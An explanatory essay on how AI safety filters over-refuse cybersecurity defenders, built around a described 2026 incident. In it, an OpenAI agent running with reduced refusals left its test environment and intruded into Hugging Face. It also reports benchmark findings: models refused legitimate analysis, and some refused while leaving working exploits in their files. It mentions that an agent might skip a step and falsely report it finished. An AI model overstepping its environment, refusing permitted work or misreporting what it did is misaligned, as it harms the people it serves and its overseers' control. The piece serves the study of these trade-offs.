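Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which also uses a language model, flagged the intrusion. Staff shut the agent out, but they still had to work out what it had done from more than 17,000 recorded events.

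They wanted AI models to read this log, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent it to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The disclosure doesn't name the models, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company later identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

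The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days. The log, which contained stolen credentials, also never left the company.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as its own models, which had left a test environment while running with reduced refusals.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 actions by the agent between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test it was taking. Hugging Face still rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell stray test code from real malware, according to Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS.

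The disclosure doesn't say how long the refusals delayed Hugging Face's staff. The delay may have been short, because they work with open-weight models every day and had the hardware to run one. A hospital or a small company might have had no other model to switch to.

### Why filters confuse defenders with attackers

An investigator might paste captured malware into a chat window to ask what it does, and the malware's author might paste in the same code to find out why it isn't working. A filter that checks only the content must either allow both requests or block both.

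The information that would separate a defender's request from an attacker's is mostly outside the text of the request. Anthropic, describing the safeguards on Fable 5, writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Identity checks and an account's history can supply some of this information. The setting matters too, because a model with no connection to other machines can explain an attack command but cannot run it. Investigators usually need an explanation rather than new attack code, so a provider could let the question through and check the answer.

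These clues can still mislead. A malware author could present a program as captured evidence and ask how a defender would recognise it. The answer would have helped GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group whose agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it.

Telling the model about one's role seems to help very little. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about hardening a system (closing off its weak points). They refused no requests for log analysis, the task that caused trouble for Hugging Face, probably because the students' requests shared little vocabulary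 with attacks.

Students who said they were authorised or on the defending team were refused more often (21.8% against 11.6% for the rest). They may have been more likely to mention their role when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues also rewrote refused requests without the claim. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. If they reran only the refused requests, the rate could not have risen, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Their explanation is still plausible, because attackers often pose as authorised testers and a model may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

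Anthropic's rules should have allowed Hugging Face's work, since they list log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign. But Anthropic also sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 on 30 June, after the US government lifted export controls on the model, the company said a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, according to The Stack. At least some of the refusals Hugging Face received were therefore probably a result Anthropic had knowingly accepted rather than a malfunction.

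### CyberDualEval

The students' requests went to models that are now two years old. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten newer ones in a study from November. Their benchmark has 430 tasks, each built around vulnerable software and divided into three phases of increasing risk:

- In the analysis phase, the model has to find a flaw in the code and explain it.
- For a proof of concept, it has to show that a known flaw is real, for example by making the program crash.
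- For a working exploit, it has to use the flaw to achieve something an attacker would want, such as reading private data.

Saebo and colleagues treat all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify because some only show that a flaw exists while others are almost finished attacks. Three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that leave an attacker less work to do. A proof of concept that scores 1 triggers the flaw but gives an attacker no real control, while one that scores 4 achieves the break-in or needs only trivial changes to do so. Scores of 1 and 2 count as safe.

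To check the scores, the researchers gave two models a finished proof of concept and asked for an exploit. For tasks with a score of 4, this raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, and the other's from 21 to 26. The scores seem to measure something real, though the experts often disagreed. In more than one in six comparisons, one expert rated a task safe and the other rated it risky.

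The measure of how well a model separates the two kinds of request is

refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1.

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. None of the ten models came close to 1. The table shows how they treated proofs of concept, and how often they completed risky requests of any kind in the part of the benchmark where the researchers could check the result.

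| Models | Safe proofs of concept refused | Risky proofs of concept refused | Risky requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | All | All | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| Three Chinese open-weight models | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3% to 63.6% |

The five models in the top row refused every risky request, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a refusal quality of 0.724. A rule that allows all analysis and blocks everything else would score 0.733, so even the best model did not distinguish harmless demonstrations from dangerous ones. Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of safe requests. Every request it accepted was for analysis, so it must have refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. But Anthropic's October guidance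 says that anyone can use its general models to find vulnerabilities in their own code. The benchmark's standard instructions did not say whose code it was, which may explain some of these refusals.

Opus 4.8 made both errors and refused the safer demonstrations more often than the risky ones. In 12 phases, the request ended in a refusal, but Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra left a working demonstration or exploit in its files. An attacker who checked the files would have had what they wanted, even though a legitimate user would have seen a refusal.

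Of the commercial models' refusals, 99.5% came from the providers' filters or a switch to another model, not from the model itself declining. The providers could therefore correct much of the excessive caution without retraining anything.

Saebo and colleagues also gave five of the models 50 of the tasks, adding a sentence about the user, such as a claim to work in security or to be testing a client's systems. Three models' responses hardly changed. Opus 5.5 became less useful to defenders because it accepted fewer safe requests, whatever the user claimed to be. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, which made it more useful to attackers.

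The study ran each model only once, and it does not report how customers in the providers' verification programmes would have fared. It also counts every exploit as something a model should refuse, although authorised testers write exploits as part of their job. The open-weight models achieved their high success rates against known flaws in an isolated laboratory, so those rates do not show how often the models would get into a defended company.

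### Weighing the two errors

A stricter filter helps fewer attackers but blocks more defenders. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each kind of request partly by how often legitimate users make it. Frequency matters because attackers are probably a small minority of the people who ask about security.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 100,000 security requests a day and that one in 1,000 comes from an attacker. The filter blocks 95% of attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of everyone else's. It then stops

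0.95 × 100 = 95 requests from attackers and

0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 legitimate requests.

About 95% of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the filter correctly allows 98% of legitimate requests. If 10,000 of 100,000 requests came from attackers, the same filter would block 9,500 of those and 1,800 legitimate ones, so only 16% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. A high share of legitimate requests among those blocked therefore does not by itself show that a filter is badly made.

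It also doesn't show that the filter does more harm than good. In the first case, the filter turns away about 21 legitimate requests for each one it stops from an attacker. This is worthwhile if helping an attacker does, on average, more than 21 times as much damage as refusing a defender. For a request to write ransomware, the damage could easily be thousands of times greater. For a request to explain a line in a log, it is probably less than 21 times greater, because the answer gives an attacker little.

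The harm from refusing a defender also varies. A student who gets no answer can try again tomorrow, but a company with an intruder in its network may lose more data every hour. A filter with one fixed setting treats both cases the same way. If attackers can get equally good help from another model, a refusal prevents less damage, which strengthens the case for allowing more requests.

### How the providers responded

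In July OpenAI added Hugging Face to its existing trusted-access programme, whose Blue tier now covers incident response and malware analysis. Axios reported in August that leading models had often been refusing requests from many defenders, so Hugging Face's experience was apparently not unusual.

Anthropic announced on 21 August that verified defenders would see fewer blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models. It also loosened the filters for ordinary customers when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity per session. The company had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve the safeguards over time, so it may have planned these changes before the intrusion.

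In the invented example, a 60% cut in wrongful blocks would reduce the number of legitimate requests refused each day from 1,998 to 799. If the filter still caught 95 attackers, legitimate requests would make up 89% of those it blocked. Axios does not report whether the looser filters let more attackers through.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, its tier for such work, within two days, down from the seven business days it first announced in October. Although that is quick for a background check, it is slow during a break-in. All the recorded activity in the Hugging Face case took less than five days. On many business accounts, an administrator must also turn on the access after approval. Companies therefore need to apply before an incident.

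Using GLM 5.2 also kept Hugging Face's data in-house, which verification wouldn't have done. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. A company investigating a theft of passwords may not want to send them to anyone else.

### Whether refusals favour attackers

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker can choose a model that rarely refuses, remove an open-weight model's refusals or use a jailbreak, while security staff often have to use products their employer has approved. Hugging Face made the same complaint in its disclosure, writing that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while the safeguards blocked its own investigation.

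CyberDualEval gives this argument some support, because the models that refused least also completed the most risky requests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stresses that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model only after the other models it tried had failed. In July, the US government was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. Such a ban could have removed that fallback too.

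The intrusion is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appeared. The intruder was a developer's internal system, with its refusals reduced for a test. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it suspected a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The case shows how a refusal can hinder a defender, but not how easily criminals can get around the safeguards on public models.

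Refusals do hinder some criminals, such as the card thief who had to fall back on an older Claude model. If a provider believed everyone who claimed to be a defender, it would help many more criminals.

Defenders and attackers can download the same open-weight models. If these are nearly as good as the restricted ones, refusals do not much hinder attackers or well-prepared defenders. If the restricted models are much better, refusals deprive both groups of valuable help. Defenders can then regain access by proving their identity, while criminals have to deceive the provider or steal an account. On this view, refusals favour attackers mainly when honest users cannot get an exemption in time. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

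This reply works better for a large company than for a small one that has never heard of the verification programmes. Lee advises testing an open-weight model before an incident, because "an exception process is not a fallback". But this testing also takes money and expertise, which small organisations are least likely to have.

Exemptions may also work less well when the defender is an agent. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused question, while an agent might skip the step and report that it has finished, leaving the machine exposed. They did not test agents. Even verified companies could have this problem, because Anthropic warns them to expect some blocks on work it allows.
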